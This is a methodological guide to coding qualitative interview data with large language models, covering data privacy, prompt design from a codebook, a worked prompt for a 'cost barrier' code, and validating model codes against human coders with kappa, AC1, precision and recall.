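The type of account determines what the provider may do with the text. On personal accounts, providers have often trained their models on conversations unless the user switched this off. Business and university contracts usually rule out training, but the team still has to check how long the provider keeps the data. OpenAI, for example, lets universities store their ChatGPT conversations in Europe, but this doesn't mean the conversations are deleted. Eligible API customers can have their data processed in Europe without prompts or answers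 being stored. Among the analysis packages, ATLAS.ti sends text to its own servers and OpenAI's and rules out training on it. MAXQDA uses servers in the EU, and its maker says that its providers delete the data after processing. NVivo's maker says, in a statement quoted by Georgia State University Library, that data is deleted immediately under an agreement with OpenAI.

AI providers can't always delete data as promised. According to Provalis Research's *Data Privacy and Generative AI*, a US court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep user data that it would normally have deleted. Copies can also remain in the researcher's own files. MAXQDA stores chats about the data in the project file, and anyone who receives the file can see them, according to MAXQDA's *AI Chat*.

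A tool may be unsuitable for a particular team's interviews even if its maker says it complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. MAXQDA's *What about data security and data privacy of AI Assist?* makes users responsible for what they send. Under the GDPR, transcripts with ID numbers in place of names are still personal data for a team that keeps the key, and health information gets extra protection. The university also needs a contract with any company that processes such data on its behalf, and a researcher's private ChatGPT subscription does not provide one. The data protection office can say which services the university has contracts for, and asking before writing the prompt saves time.

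### When only a local model will do

Data should not go to an outside provider under any contract if the consent form or a data agreement says it will stay on the institution's machines. The same applies if nobody can disguise the speakers without removing what the team wants to code, and exposure could lead to deportation, arrest or violence. The undocumented immigrants and exiles in Schroeder and colleagues' examples fall into this second group.

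A local tool can run on an institution's servers as well as on a laptop. Baylor University Libraries' *Academic Support Services for Local AI* describes a service that analyses research data on the researcher's computer or on secure university hardware. The health services team used a version of GPT-4 that an academic medical centre runs on a closed network and has approved for patient information. An ethics board may accept such a system even if using it would breach a consent form that rules out any outside company, so researchers have to check who operates the servers.

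A team that keeps the data in-house may have to use a weaker model. If the local model misses too many cost barriers in the validation sample, the team can try a larger one on a university server or code by hand. It can use a more accurate commercial model only if the patients agree to it.

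## Turning a codebook into a prompt

The outpatient team wrote its "cost barrier" entry for two people who had already argued over the hard cases. A model has only the prompt, so the team has to turn the entry into instructions that make sense to someone who missed those arguments. The team first needs a development sample of, say, 60 segments that two people code by hand and that the team can reread as often as it likes while revising the prompt. It doesn't use the 200 segments of the validation sample until the prompt is final.

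### The segment and its surroundings

The script should send one segment per prompt. Batches save money but seem to reduce accuracy. Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, had ChatGPT sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases by policy topic, 50 at a time. ChatGPT tended to become less precise and fall back on broader topics somewhere between the 30th and 40th summary. They noticed this while working and did not measure it, but a script that starts afresh for each segment avoids the problem.

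Long segments can also cause trouble. ChatGPT struggled with summaries that touched on several themes because it had no instruction on which theme should decide the topic. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score interviews with teachers on four mathematical themes, the interviews it scored correctly on all four were shorter on average, by 41 to 92 tokens (roughly, words) depending on the prompt. For the theme of two quantities changing together, however, GPT-4.1 did better on longer interviews when given the best prompts, possibly because the evidence was spread over several remarks. Cutting every segment as short as possible is therefore a bad rule. For "cost barrier", a full answer to one interview question is a reasonable length.

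The team also includes the interviewer's question, since an answer like "Yes, twice" can't be understood without it. The question is in the team's own words, so sending it usually reveals little about the patient. If applying a code also requires the patient's earlier remarks, the prompt should put them under a separate heading and label them as context only. Otherwise the model may find a cost barrier in the previous answer and assign it to the current one, and the team will count it twice. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses this kind of layout for deductive coding, with clearly marked sections for the text, the code and the task.

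### Writing down what the coders know

ChatGPT made many of its errors on the court cases because its prompt left out rules that the human coders followed. The human coders assigned every tax case to "Macroeconomics" and usually put labour disputes in the entertainment industry under "Culture". ChatGPT sensibly but incorrectly filed the tax cases under government operations or commerce and the entertainers' disputes under labour. It also chose "Labor" for a case about a miners' union that the human coders had assigned to "Energy", and the researcher had to tell it that "coal mines" was the phrase that mattered.

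Halterman and Keith's *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by an incomplete codebook definition from errors in applying a complete one. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of the second kind, but if the definition is incomplete, it will get the same cases wrong as a less accurate model.

The team can find gaps in its entry by giving the entry and 20 development segments to a colleague who was not in the discussions. Every question the colleague asks identifies something the entry should state. For example, the colleague might ask whether prescribed medicines count as outpatient care. The example about the tablets implies that they do, but the definition doesn't say so. The colleague might also ask whether the code applies to a patient who borrowed money and went, and whether the patient has to mention an amount. The entry should state that the code does not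 apply to patients who borrowed money and got the care, and that the patient does not have to mention an amount.

A language model can help with the drafting. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the published article from each study and asked it for a definition of at most ten words, rules for answering yes and no, borderline cases and a few keywords. This produces a first version quickly, but a model can't supply a rule that the coders agreed on and never wrote down.

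### Choosing the words

Dunivin's study of newspaper passages about W.E.B. Du Bois, the American scholar and activist, shows how much individual words can matter. It used nine codes, such as whether a passage describes Du Bois as an activist or mentions something named after him. Two people coded 111 passages and resolved their disagreements, and Dunivin compared GPT-4's codes with theirs while revising the definitions. For the "Activist" code, kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after Dunivin expanded the definition to cover activism that was "either explicitly noted or clearly implied through context". For another code, GPT-4 did not count social criticism as "activism" even when instructed to, so Dunivin changed the word to "advocacy".

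A code's name can mislead a model in the same way. Dunivin had a code called "Academic Repute" for passages in which an academic engages with Du Bois's work. People understood it, but GPT-4 kept taking it to mean Du Bois's own standing as an academic. Rewriting the definition didn't help, but renaming the code "Out of the Mouth of Academics" did, even with the original definition. Dunivin (2024) called the improvement dramatic in *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, the first version of the study.

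The published version is more cautious. With the new name and a slightly revised definition, kappa rose only from 0.59 to 0.63. The number of passages that GPT-4 gave the code fell from 45 to 28, close to the human coders' 30, but the totals and agreement rates imply that GPT-4 still made about 16 errors, down from 21. It wrongly applied the code 7 times instead of 18 and missed it 9 times instead of 3. The new name is better for counting passages, but a researcher who wants to read every relevant passage might prefer the old one.

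"Cost barrier" is a similarly weak name because it suggests any cost that gets in the way, and one of the team's coders first read it that way. The prompt will therefore call the code "Care lost because of cost", but the team's data file can keep the shorter name.

### Rules, and whether the model follows them

Detailed rules help most when a codebook makes fine distinctions. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models sort what one political actor had done to another into 15 categories. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a category or applies one wrongly. The average was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for easily confused categories added. In their codebook, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, staging one is a protest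 and ending one is a concession. The outpatient team similarly has to separate patients who expect to miss care from patients who have missed it. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the full codebook barely helped, because the two category names were already clear enough.

The layout of the rules matters too. Halterman and Keith rewrote existing political science codebooks so that each category had a definition, notes on what else it includes and what it excludes, and, where available, examples of both. For a codebook on protests, this raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.65 with Mistral-7B and from 0.48 to 0.61 with Llama-8B. It made no clear difference for a codebook on party manifestos.

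Exclusion rules are the ones models ignore most easily. In the manifesto codebook, the category for expanding welfare excludes education, but Mistral-7B still gave that label to a sentence supporting more money for education. Halterman and Keith also tested exclusions directly by adding a rule that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and adding a remark about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both the rule and the remark are present. To pass, it had to be right with both, with neither, and with each one alone, and both models they tested did poorly.

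This was one of seven tests they designed to find out whether a model uses the codebook. The first four, which need no human codes, check whether the model returns only valid labels, can name a category when given its exact definition, can label the codebook's own examples, and gives the same answers when the categories are reordered. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did well on the first three, so they could find the definitions in the prompt, but every model tested was sensitive to the order of the categories.

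The other two tests separate the definition from the name. In one, the researchers replaced informative names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on. In the other, they shuffled the names, so that the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". Both models did worse, whereas a model that worked only from the definitions would have scored as well as before. After most of the other guidance had been removed, Mistral-7B scored better without the definitions than with them.

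*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the shuffling test. On the protest codebook, Mistral-7B followed the shuffled definitions for 11 percent of documents and gave the original label for 56 percent. In a smaller test, Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, followed the shuffled definitions for 25 percent and gave the original label for 57 percent. Further training on human-coded documents made the models more accurate on the normal codebook, but also more likely to give the original labels when the definitions were shuffled.

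Shuffling the category names is an extreme test, since few researchers would call a riot an assassination. A model that fails it might still correctly apply a definition that slightly narrows a familiar category, and Mishra and colleagues note that they did not test this. The tests do show that a model can achieve good accuracy from the names alone, which is a problem for a team whose definition differs from the everyday meaning.

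The outpatient team can check whether the model distinguishes patients who have already gone without care from those who might by editing segments from the development sample. One patient says, "They wanted ninety dollars for the follow-up, so I never booked it." If the team changes the ending to "so I might not book it", the code should change from 1 to 0. A model that returns 1 for both is probably coding cost barriers in general. Dunivin found that GPT-4 followed instructions about what to do more readily than instructions about what not to do, and rules near the start of a definition more readily than later ones. The team therefore puts "the patient has already gone without some care" near the top and repeats the point among the exclusions.

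### Worked examples

Including one example of each code in the prompt seems to improve agreement with expert coders more than adding further examples does. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-3 to code 668 questions that French-speaking children had asked out of curiosity. One set of codes recorded whether a question called for a simple fact ("How big is a dinosaur?") or an explanation ("Why were dinosaurs so big?"). The other sorted questions into four kinds of sentence structure. The prompts contained no examples, one example per code or five. Agreement with the experts rose most when the prompt went from no examples to one per code, and increasing that to five added little.

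The study also compared two prompt layouts. One followed the order of a codebook, giving the code, its description and then the examples. The other began with each example and explained why it had its code. The codebook layout did better. The study's main results were a kappa of 0.61 for the kind of answer and 0.38 for sentence structure. Two experts using the same codebook had reached 0.88 and 0.90, so GPT-3 was far from replacing either of them.

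Dunivin had the opposite experience with examples. Details from them influenced GPT-4's decisions about other passages. The passages were whole paragraphs with several people and claims in them, so each example included a lot of irrelevant material. Dunivin left the examples out but still expects them to help with most coding tasks. Short examples that differ on one point, like the two in the "cost barrier" entry, seem safest.

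How many examples to include is less clear. Tang and colleagues tested prompts with three to seven examples on five interviews, each with four scores. The prompts with three, five, six and seven examples got identical results, and the one with four did worse, but the difference was only two scores out of 20. The test was too small to show which number works best.

If a team already has thousands of coded texts, which the outpatient team does not, the script can look up the ones most similar to each new segment and use them as examples. Mishra and colleagues found that including 20 similar examples per prompt raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the violence codebook from 0.55 to 0.77. Random examples made the results worse. Copying the most common code among the similar texts worked almost as well as using the language model, so most of the gain did not depend on the model.

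An example can also override a rule. When Mishra and colleagues switched the codes on the examples but left the definitions correct, F1 on the violence codebook fell from 0.77 to 0.46. So the team has to reread the examples whenever it changes a rule. If an early draft had used the rural patient's remark about dropping a visit as a positive example, and nobody had removed it after adding the rule about imagined costs, the model might well have kept coding such remarks as 1.

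### One code at a time, or the whole codebook

GPT-4's average kappa on Dunivin's nine codes was 0.60 when one prompt contained the whole codebook and 0.68 when each code had its own prompt, compared with 0.78 between the two human coders. Five of the nine codes scored about the same either way, but kappa for the code that marks mentions of something named after Du Bois rose from 0.75 to 1.00.

Halterman and Keith found no such gain in preliminary experiments with small models, perhaps because their codebooks allow only one code per document. *Introducing HALC* (2025), which describes a procedure for testing combinations of prompt elements, raises the related concern that a model shown only one entry can't consider the rest of the codebook, as human coders do even when deciding about one category. Separate prompts therefore suit codes that can overlap, as in the outpatient study, if each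 entry defines where the neighbouring codes begin. The "cost barrier" entry does this by excluding distance and waiting time.

A prompt with one code also avoids any effect from the order of the entries. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the categories in their most detailed codebook and changed nothing else, 21 percent of the answers changed. But with ten codes, separate prompts would require the outpatient team to send 52,000 prompts instead of 5,200. If that costs too much, the team can put the whole codebook in one prompt and use the development sample to see which codes the model applies less accurately.

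### The reason before the code

A model writes its answer in order, and each word depends on the words before it. If it writes the reason before the code, it sets out some evidence before it chooses, whereas a reason written after the code comes too late to affect the choice. A reason written first may still not reflect how the model decided.

In Dunivin's study, asking GPT-4 to give a reason before coding a passage raised average kappa from 0.59 to 0.68 with one code per prompt, and from 0.46 to 0.60 with the whole codebook in the prompt. Kappa for the "Activist" code rose from 0.65 to 0.81. For a code covering activists who invoke Du Bois, it rose from 0.09 to 0.30, which is still too low to use.

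Tang and colleagues give the clearest warning about this technique. They tested their procedure, Smart Coder, on 60 interviews that they had not used to develop the prompts. The model scored each interview 0, 1 or 2 on each theme, and they compared these scores with the ones the two experts had agreed on. They varied whether they had refined the prompt beforehand, whether they used a single answer or the majority of ten, and whether the model had to reason in steps. The steps were to find the relevant text, compare it with the definition, judge the strength of the evidence and choose a score.

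| Prompt, single answer | Kappa without reasoning steps | Kappa with reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Refined | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With the refined prompt, the share of interviews with all four scores right also rose, from 33 to 47 percent. Taking the majority of ten answers made much less difference. The study covers one model and one dataset and reports no significance tests, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to make up its own rules when the given ones are vague. The team should therefore settle its definitions before experimenting with reasoning. He and colleagues found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning in their small models, even with a detailed codebook.

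Hila and Hauser report the largest improvement. They compared four ways of getting ChatGPT to assign the court cases to the 21 topics of the Comparative Agendas Project, a scheme for comparing the issues governments deal with.

| What ChatGPT received | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Names of the topics | 0.353 |
| Names and labelled examples | 0.457 |
| Names and definitions | 0.445 |
| Names, step-by-step reasoning and correction on three training cases | 0.744 |

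The last result can't be credited to reasoning alone, because a researcher also questioned ChatGPT about three cases, pointed out contrary evidence when it was wrong, and had it draw up rules of thumb. That conversation probably passed on some of the coders' unwritten rules. Hila and Hauser had also worked through the whole dataset with ChatGPT while developing their prompts, so the procedure wasn't tested on new cases. A team can get some of the benefit of that conversation by writing its coders' unwritten rules into the prompt, where other people can read them.

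### The full prompt for "cost barrier"

The script also has to be able to read the answer. Dunivin had GPT-4 write its reason first and end with "Codes Applied:" and the code. JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read, also works and carries less risk of confusion. The field for the reason has to come first, as it does in *Introducing HALC*.

Format problems grow with the number of categories. In samples that Halterman and Keith checked by hand, Mistral-7B broke the label instructions in 45 percent of its answers with the 142-category manifesto codebook and in none with the 12-category violence codebook. Hila and Hauser found that ChatGPT did much worse when it had to return each topic's number instead of its name. Answers of 1 and 0 should be safe for a single code, but with 20 categories in one prompt, the model should write the category's name and the script can convert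 it to a number.

The team's first full version looks like this. The script fills in the two places in square brackets.

```text
Decide whether one code applies to a passage from an interview
with a patient about outpatient care.

CODE
Care lost because of cost

DEFINITION
The patient put off, skipped, cut short or stopped their own
outpatient care because of what it would cost them.
Outpatient care means appointments, tests, treatment and
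prescribed medicines.
Cost means a fee, the price of a medicine, travel expenses such
as fuel, or pay lost by going.

APPLY THE CODE WHEN BOTH ARE TRUE
- The patient has already gone without some care.
- The patient says or clearly implies that cost was a reason.
  They do not have to name an amount or use the word "cost".

DO NOT APPLY THE CODE WHEN
- The patient complains about a price but got the care as
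  planned, even if they had to borrow money.
- The obstacle is distance or waiting time, with no mention of
  money.
- The patient only expects or imagines going without care.
- Someone other than the patient went without care.

EXAMPLES
"I took the tablets every other day until I got paid."
Applies. The patient cut down a prescribed medicine because of
money.

"Parking there is a rip-off, but I go every month."
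Does not apply. The patient got the care as planned.

"If they put the fee up again, I'll have to stop."
Does not apply. The patient has not gone without care yet.

INTERVIEWER'S QUESTION (for context only)
[question]

PASSAGE TO CODE
[segment]

TASK
First compare the passage with the definition and the rules in
one or two sentences. Then write 1 if the code applies and 0 if
it does not. Answer only in this format:
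{"reason": "your sentences", "code": 1 or 0}
```

The team made up the third example to illustrate the rule about imagined costs. If the team uses a real segment as an example, it has to remove that segment from both samples, because the prompt would contain the answer for it.

### Revising on the development sample

The team runs the prompt on its 60 development segments and reads the reasons, starting with the segments where the model and the human coders disagree. Suppose one patient said, "They dock us if we leave before two, so I stopped going to the Tuesday clinic." Both coders gave this a 1 because the patient would have lost pay. The model returns 0 with this reason: "The patient stopped going because the clinic clashed with work. This is a scheduling problem, and the patient does not mention a cost."

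The team could not have told from the 0 alone what went wrong. The model might have overlooked the missed care or found no cause for it in the patient's account. The model's reason suggests that it did not recognise docked pay as a cost, although the definition includes lost pay. The team adds a sentence after the definition of cost: "Lost pay counts even if the patient describes it as a problem with work."

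The team then runs all 60 segments again, including those that were right before. The patient with the docked pay now gets a 1, but so does a patient who said, "My supervisor wouldn't give me Tuesdays off, so I gave up on the clinic." The reason given is that problems with work count as a cost. The new sentence fixes one error and causes another, which also happened to Dunivin. The team replaces it with two sentences: "Pay that the patient would lose by going counts as a cost, even if the patient describes it as a problem with work. Being refused time off does not count unless the patient mentions losing pay." On the third run, both segments are coded correctly.

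These changes only spell out what the coders already meant, so the human codes don't need to change. If the team had decided that being refused time off should count after all, it would have changed the code itself, and people would have to recheck both samples. Dunivin warns of a worse problem, where researchers revise the human codes to match the model's interpretation. The team can guard against this by writing down its reason for changing a definition before checking how the change affects agreement.

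Not every error needs a new rule. Dunivin revised a definition when the model's reasons repeatedly pointed to the same misunderstanding. A prompt with a special rule for each of 12 unusual segments will do well on those segments but may do worse on the other 5,000. Some of the reasons behind correct codes are also worth reading. If the model gives the patient with the tablets a 1 because "the patient complains about the price of medicine", it will probably get the next complaint about prices wrong.

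The development sample can't show how accurate the finished prompt is, because the team has fitted the prompt to it. Dunivin revised the definitions on the same 111 passages that produced the average kappa of 0.68, so that figure is probably too high. In the published version, Dunivin acknowledges this risk and suggests splitting the passages into two sets. Tang and colleagues developed their prompt on 12 interviews, using seven as a source of examples and five to try out prompts, and then tested it on 60 new interviews. The chosen prompt reached a kappa of 0.74 on the five trial interviews and, without reasoning steps, 0.49 on the new ones. Some of the drop could be chance, because the first test had only 20 scores, but a team that had stopped at 0.74 would have badly overestimated its prompt's accuracy.

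### Which findings still hold for newer models

Much of this advice comes from studies of models that few researchers would choose today. Even some recent studies used older models, often because researchers can download them and repeat the test exactly.

| Finding | Models first tested | Known tests on models from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first example brings the largest gain | GPT-3 | None. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 but had no version without examples. |
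| A clearer code name changes which errors the model makes | GPT-4, version of November 2023 | None |
| One code per prompt beats the whole codebook | GPT-4, version of November 2023 | None |
| A reason before the code improves agreement | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4.1, where reasoning steps helped with a refined prompt and hurt with an unrefined one |
| Reasoning combined with correction beats definitions alone | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o1-mini | GPT-4.5 dates from 2025, but Hila and Hauser give no separate result for it. |
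| Models rely on names more than on definitions | Mistral-7B and Llama-8B | None. Two studies from 2026 repeated the tests, but only on open models from before 2025. |

Complete definitions are the most likely to remain necessary, because the model never receives the information they leave out. The advantage of one code per prompt is less certain, since newer models generally handle long instructions better. Asking for a reason may also improve accuracy less with models that already reason before they answer, but the team would still want the reasons to help find faults in its prompt.

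The outpatient team can try most of these choices on the model it plans to use. Testing two versions of the prompt on the 60-segment development sample takes only 120 calls. If the versions differ by two or three correct codes, the difference could easily be chance, and the team may as well keep the shorter or cheaper one. If one version gets ten more segments right, the team should use it, even if the other worked better with GPT-4.

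## Checking the model's codes against human coders

Before the model codes all 5,200 segments, the outpatient team tests its prompt on the 200 segments of the validation sample. The team wants to know how often the model's codes for "cost barrier" would match those of trained human coders.

### Drawing the sample and coding it

The script draws 100 segments at random from each group of patients, so the sample has the same mix of groups as the full data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends stratifying this way if a team plans to compare subgroups.

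Two people who know the codebook independently code all 200 segments without seeing the model's codes or reasons. The guide also allows a faster method, in which a strong model proposes the codes and people verify them. But a coder who has just read a plausible 0 may not look for the half-sentence that makes the segment a 1, which would probably make agreement with the model too high.

The team first compares the two human coders with each other. Suppose both apply the code to the same 17 segments, one applies it to 3 more, and the other to 4 different ones, giving a kappa of 0.81. They discuss the seven disagreements and agree that 20 segments have the code. The team uses these agreed answers as the human reference codes and treats them as correct for now, although people make mistakes too. To see whether the model does as well as a person, the team should also compare it with each coder's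 original answers, because the discussion will have removed some of the coders' mistakes from the reference codes.

The team also decides what result it would accept before anyone looks at the model's codes, because afterward it could talk itself into accepting any result. Many researchers rely on a scale by Landis and Koch, which calls a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. It is better to base the threshold on what the study needs. The outpatient team wants to count cost barriers, so it requires the model to find at least 75 percent of them and to be right at least 70 percent of the time when it applies the code. A study with ten codes needs a separate comparison for each, because the average can be good even when one code fails.

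### Seven figures from one table

The comparison of the model with the human reference codes looks like this:

| | Model: 1 | Model: 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: 1 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| People: 0 | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

In the formulas below, *a* is the number of segments that both the human coders and the model coded 1 (16), *b* is the number that only the humans coded 1 (4), *c* is the number that only the model coded 1 (12), and *d* is the number that neither coded 1 (168).

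| Measure | Formula | Result | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (A) | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.92 | How often the people and the model made the same decision |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − E) / (1 − E) | 0.62 | How far they agreed beyond what their code frequencies would give by chance |
| Gwet's AC1 | (A − G) / (1 − G) | 0.90 | How far they agreed beyond chance, with a much smaller deduction when a code is rare |
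| Precision | a / (a + c) | 0.57 | What share of the model's 1s are right |
| Recall | a / (a + b) | 0.80 | What share of the people's 1s the model found |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.67 | Precision and recall combined |
| Jaccard similarity | a / (a + b + c) | 0.50 | Of the segments that either side coded 1, what share both did |

E is the expected agreement if the human coders and the model had coded independently. The human coders applied the code to 10 percent of the segments and the model to 14 percent. By chance, both would apply the code to 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014 of the segments and both would leave it off 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.774, so E is 0.788. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or 0.62. For AC1, the team averages the two shares to get *q* = 0.12 and calculates G = 2q(1 − q) = 0.211. AC1 is therefore (0.92 − 0.211) / (1 − 0.211), or 0.90.

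AC1 is much higher than the Jaccard similarity of 0.50 because AC1 counts as agreement the 168 segments that neither the people nor the model coded as a cost barrier, while Jaccard ignores them. If the team added 800 segments about opening hours, and both the people and the model coded all of them 0, AC1 would rise to 0.98 and kappa to 0.66, even though the model would be no better at identifying cost barriers. Precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard would stay the same.

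A researcher who wants to read every passage about cost should look mainly at recall. One who plans to count the passages, or quote them without checking, also needs good precision. F1 can't replace these two figures. When Tai and Li tested a model on news reports of political violence with the original codebook, F1 was 0.67 for riots and 0.70 for conventional attacks on government forces. But the model missed almost half of the riots (precision 0.87, recall 0.54), while it found most of the attacks but applied that label too freely (precision 0.60, recall 0.82). For the same reason, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which tests models that select studies for literature reviews, separately reports how many relevant studies the models missed.

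For a single code, Jaccard adds nothing to F1, because each can be calculated from the other. It is more useful for comparing all the codes on a segment. If a person assigns "cost barrier" and "staff attitudes" and the model assigns those two plus "waiting time", the similarity is 2/3. The team averages this over the segments, after deciding how to treat segments that neither the person nor the model coded, where the formula divides zero by zero. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) shows why it helps to give partial credit. Three models coded students' survey answers, and all three chose identical sets of codes for 38 to 82 percent of answers, depending on the question. The lowest figure came from a question whose answers received 2.6 codes on average, so one minor disagreement was enough to prevent a match.

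### LLM-assisted content analysis, an early worked procedure

In 2023, Chew and colleagues described a complete procedure that includes these comparisons. The team first has the model apply a draft codebook to uncoded documents, tests whether it seems to be guessing, reads its reasons and revises the codebook. The model and one or more people then code a small calibration sample. Ideally two people code it, so the team can compare the model's agreement with a person to the agreement between people. If the model does no worse, it codes all the documents or a large random sample of them. If it does worse on some codes, the team revises their definitions or codes them another way.

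Chew and colleagues had GPT-3.5 code 100 documents from each of four public datasets. They compared the original human codes with the model's codes and with new codes by their own team.

| Dataset | Codes | AC1 between people | AC1 between original coders and model | Seconds per document, person / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by Donald Trump | 13, any number per tweet | 0.73 to 1.00 | 0.18 to 0.98 | 72 / 52 |
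| Reports on water problems in Ukraine | 5, any number per report | 0.23 to 0.97 | 0.55 to 0.88 | 108 / 16 |
| BBC news articles | 5, one per article | 0.76 | 0.85 | 72 / 4 |
| Texts disputing climate science | 28, one per text | 0.65 | 0.59 | 144 / 4 |

The model matched or beat the new human coders' figure in many rows of the detailed results, but that figure was sometimes easy to beat. The new coders had no specialist knowledge and worked only from the published codebooks. They applied "environmental problem" to 8 of the 100 water reports, while the original coders had applied it to 51. The demonstration also used the same tweets for development and calibration, whereas a real project should draw new documents for calibration.

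The test for guessing needs no human codes. Chew and colleagues reason that a model that can't interpret a yes-or-no code will apply it to about half the documents, so they use a binomial test to check whether the actual share differs from 50 percent. With 100 documents, the test flags a code if the model applies it to between 40 and 60 of them. (When only one code is allowed per document, they test against an even split between all the codes.) The test flagged four of the 13 tweet codes: hashtags, @ signs, words in capitals and references to an individual. Those four also had the lowest agreement between the model and human coders.

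But the test also flagged two codes in the water reports, "environmental problem" and "pollution", which the model had applied 53 and 47 times. The model's reasons mostly made sense, and Chew and colleagues concluded that it had not been coding at random. A code that applies to about half the documents will always cause this kind of false alarm. For a rare code, the more worrying mistake is missing a real failure, since a model that never applied "cost barrier" would easily pass the test.

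The hashtag code had the worst result. AC1 was 0.96 between the human coders but 0.18 between the original coders and the model. The original coders applied the code to 12 tweets, and the model applied it to 57. Together with the AC1, these counts imply that the model found all 12 and wrongly added 45 others. It probably wasn't guessing, since a coin toss would have found only about six of the 12. Chew and colleagues attribute the problem to the way GPT-3.5 splits text into fragments, which makes single characters hard for it to detect. In one tweet, the model cited a nonexistent hashtag before the word "Lowest". An ordinary text search for "#" will solve this problem, which a better codebook can't fully do. The problem with the code for individuals is easier to fix. The model applied that code to political parties because a party consists of individuals.

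#### The dispute over AC1

Chew and colleagues preferred AC1 to kappa because many of their codes were rare. When two coders mark a code absent from almost every document, a few disagreements can make kappa very low even though the coders agree on nearly all the documents. The gap between the two measures was large in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the online backlash over OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two people applied ten codes to 1,482 posts and agreed on 94.9 percent of the decisions. Average AC1 was 0.93, while average kappa was about 0.51. The paper also treats AC1 as the better measure for rare codes.

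AC1 rests on a different idea of chance agreement. Gwet assumes that coders are certain about some segments and guess at random on the others, so they can agree by chance only where at least one of them guessed. If a code is very rare, Gwet infers that there was little guessing, so AC1 deducts little for chance.

Dunivin objects that AC1 favours agreement on noes over agreement on yeses, which makes the results of Chew and colleagues hard to evaluate. The objection draws on Vach and Gerke (2023). *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* points out that G is the rate at which two unrelated coders with the same code frequency would *disagree*. If percent agreement stays the same while a code gets rarer, AC1 therefore rises and kappa falls. In one of the paper's examples, with yes and no swapped here, two coders each apply a code to 10 percent of the segments but never to the same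 one. They agree on 80 percent of the segments, the lowest figure possible at those frequencies, yet kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

Chew and colleagues' results include a similar case. For the code "references marginalized groups", AC1 between the original coders and the model was 0.94. The original coders had applied the code to four tweets and the model to two. These figures are only possible if the model missed all four and applied the code to two others, which makes kappa about −0.03. Four tweets are too few to show that the model can't apply this code, but nobody would suspect a problem from an AC1 of 0.94.

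The outpatient team can also compare the model with a script that codes every segment 0. The script would agree with the human coders on 90 percent of the sample and get an AC1 of 0.89, almost the same as the model's 0.90, but its kappa and recall would both be zero. This seems a decisive reason not to rely on AC1 alone for a rare code. Kappa does vary a lot when positives are scarce, but the remedy is to find more positives and look at precision and recall. A team that also reports AC1 shouldn't describe it with Landis and Koch's labels, which Vach and Gerke say were meant only for kappa.

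### How many positives the sample holds

The outpatient team's recall of 0.80 comes from only 20 segments. With 16 found out of 20, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the model could be missing 8 percent of the cost barriers or 42 percent. (These intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small counts.) The interval narrows slowly as the number of positives grows:

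| Positives in the sample | Found by the model | 95% interval for recall | Random segments needed if 10% have the code | If 3% have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 200 | about 670 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 500 | about 1,670 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 1,000 | about 3,330 |

At a minute per segment, 1,000 segments would take each coder almost 17 hours. Comparing groups requires an even larger sample. Suppose a sample of 200 segments contains 20 cost barriers, 10 of them from rural patients, and the model finds 8 of those 10. The 95% confidence interval for the model's recall among rural patients then runs from 0.49 to 0.94. A sample of this size therefore can't show whether the model misses cost barriers more often for rural patients than for others, unless the difference is very large.

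Advice about sample size often concerns overall accuracy. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a guide for linguists, suggests a margin of error of one percentage point. The usual formula is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01², where p is the expected accuracy. An accuracy of 96 percent gives 1,475 segments, or about 1,150 after correcting for the outpatient study's total of only 5,200. That sample would estimate overall accuracy very precisely, but only about 115 of its segments would contain a cost barrier. For a rare code, the team should first decide how many positives it needs and then calculate the number of segments from that.

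Tai and Li aimed for about 100 documents per category, based on a rule for testing whether a revised codebook works better than the old one on the same documents. The revision has to correct about eight documents before the improvement clearly exceeds chance, so if an error affects a share p of the documents in a category, the team needs roughly 8/p documents from that category. For example, if the model misses lost pay in 8 percent of cost barriers, the team needs about 100 cost barriers to show that a new sentence in the prompt has fixed the error. This is a minimum, because the rule assumes that the new sentence causes no new errors.

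A team can bootstrap a 95 percent interval for kappa or F1. A program draws 200 segments from the sample of 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. For the outpatient team's kappa of 0.62, the interval would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.8.

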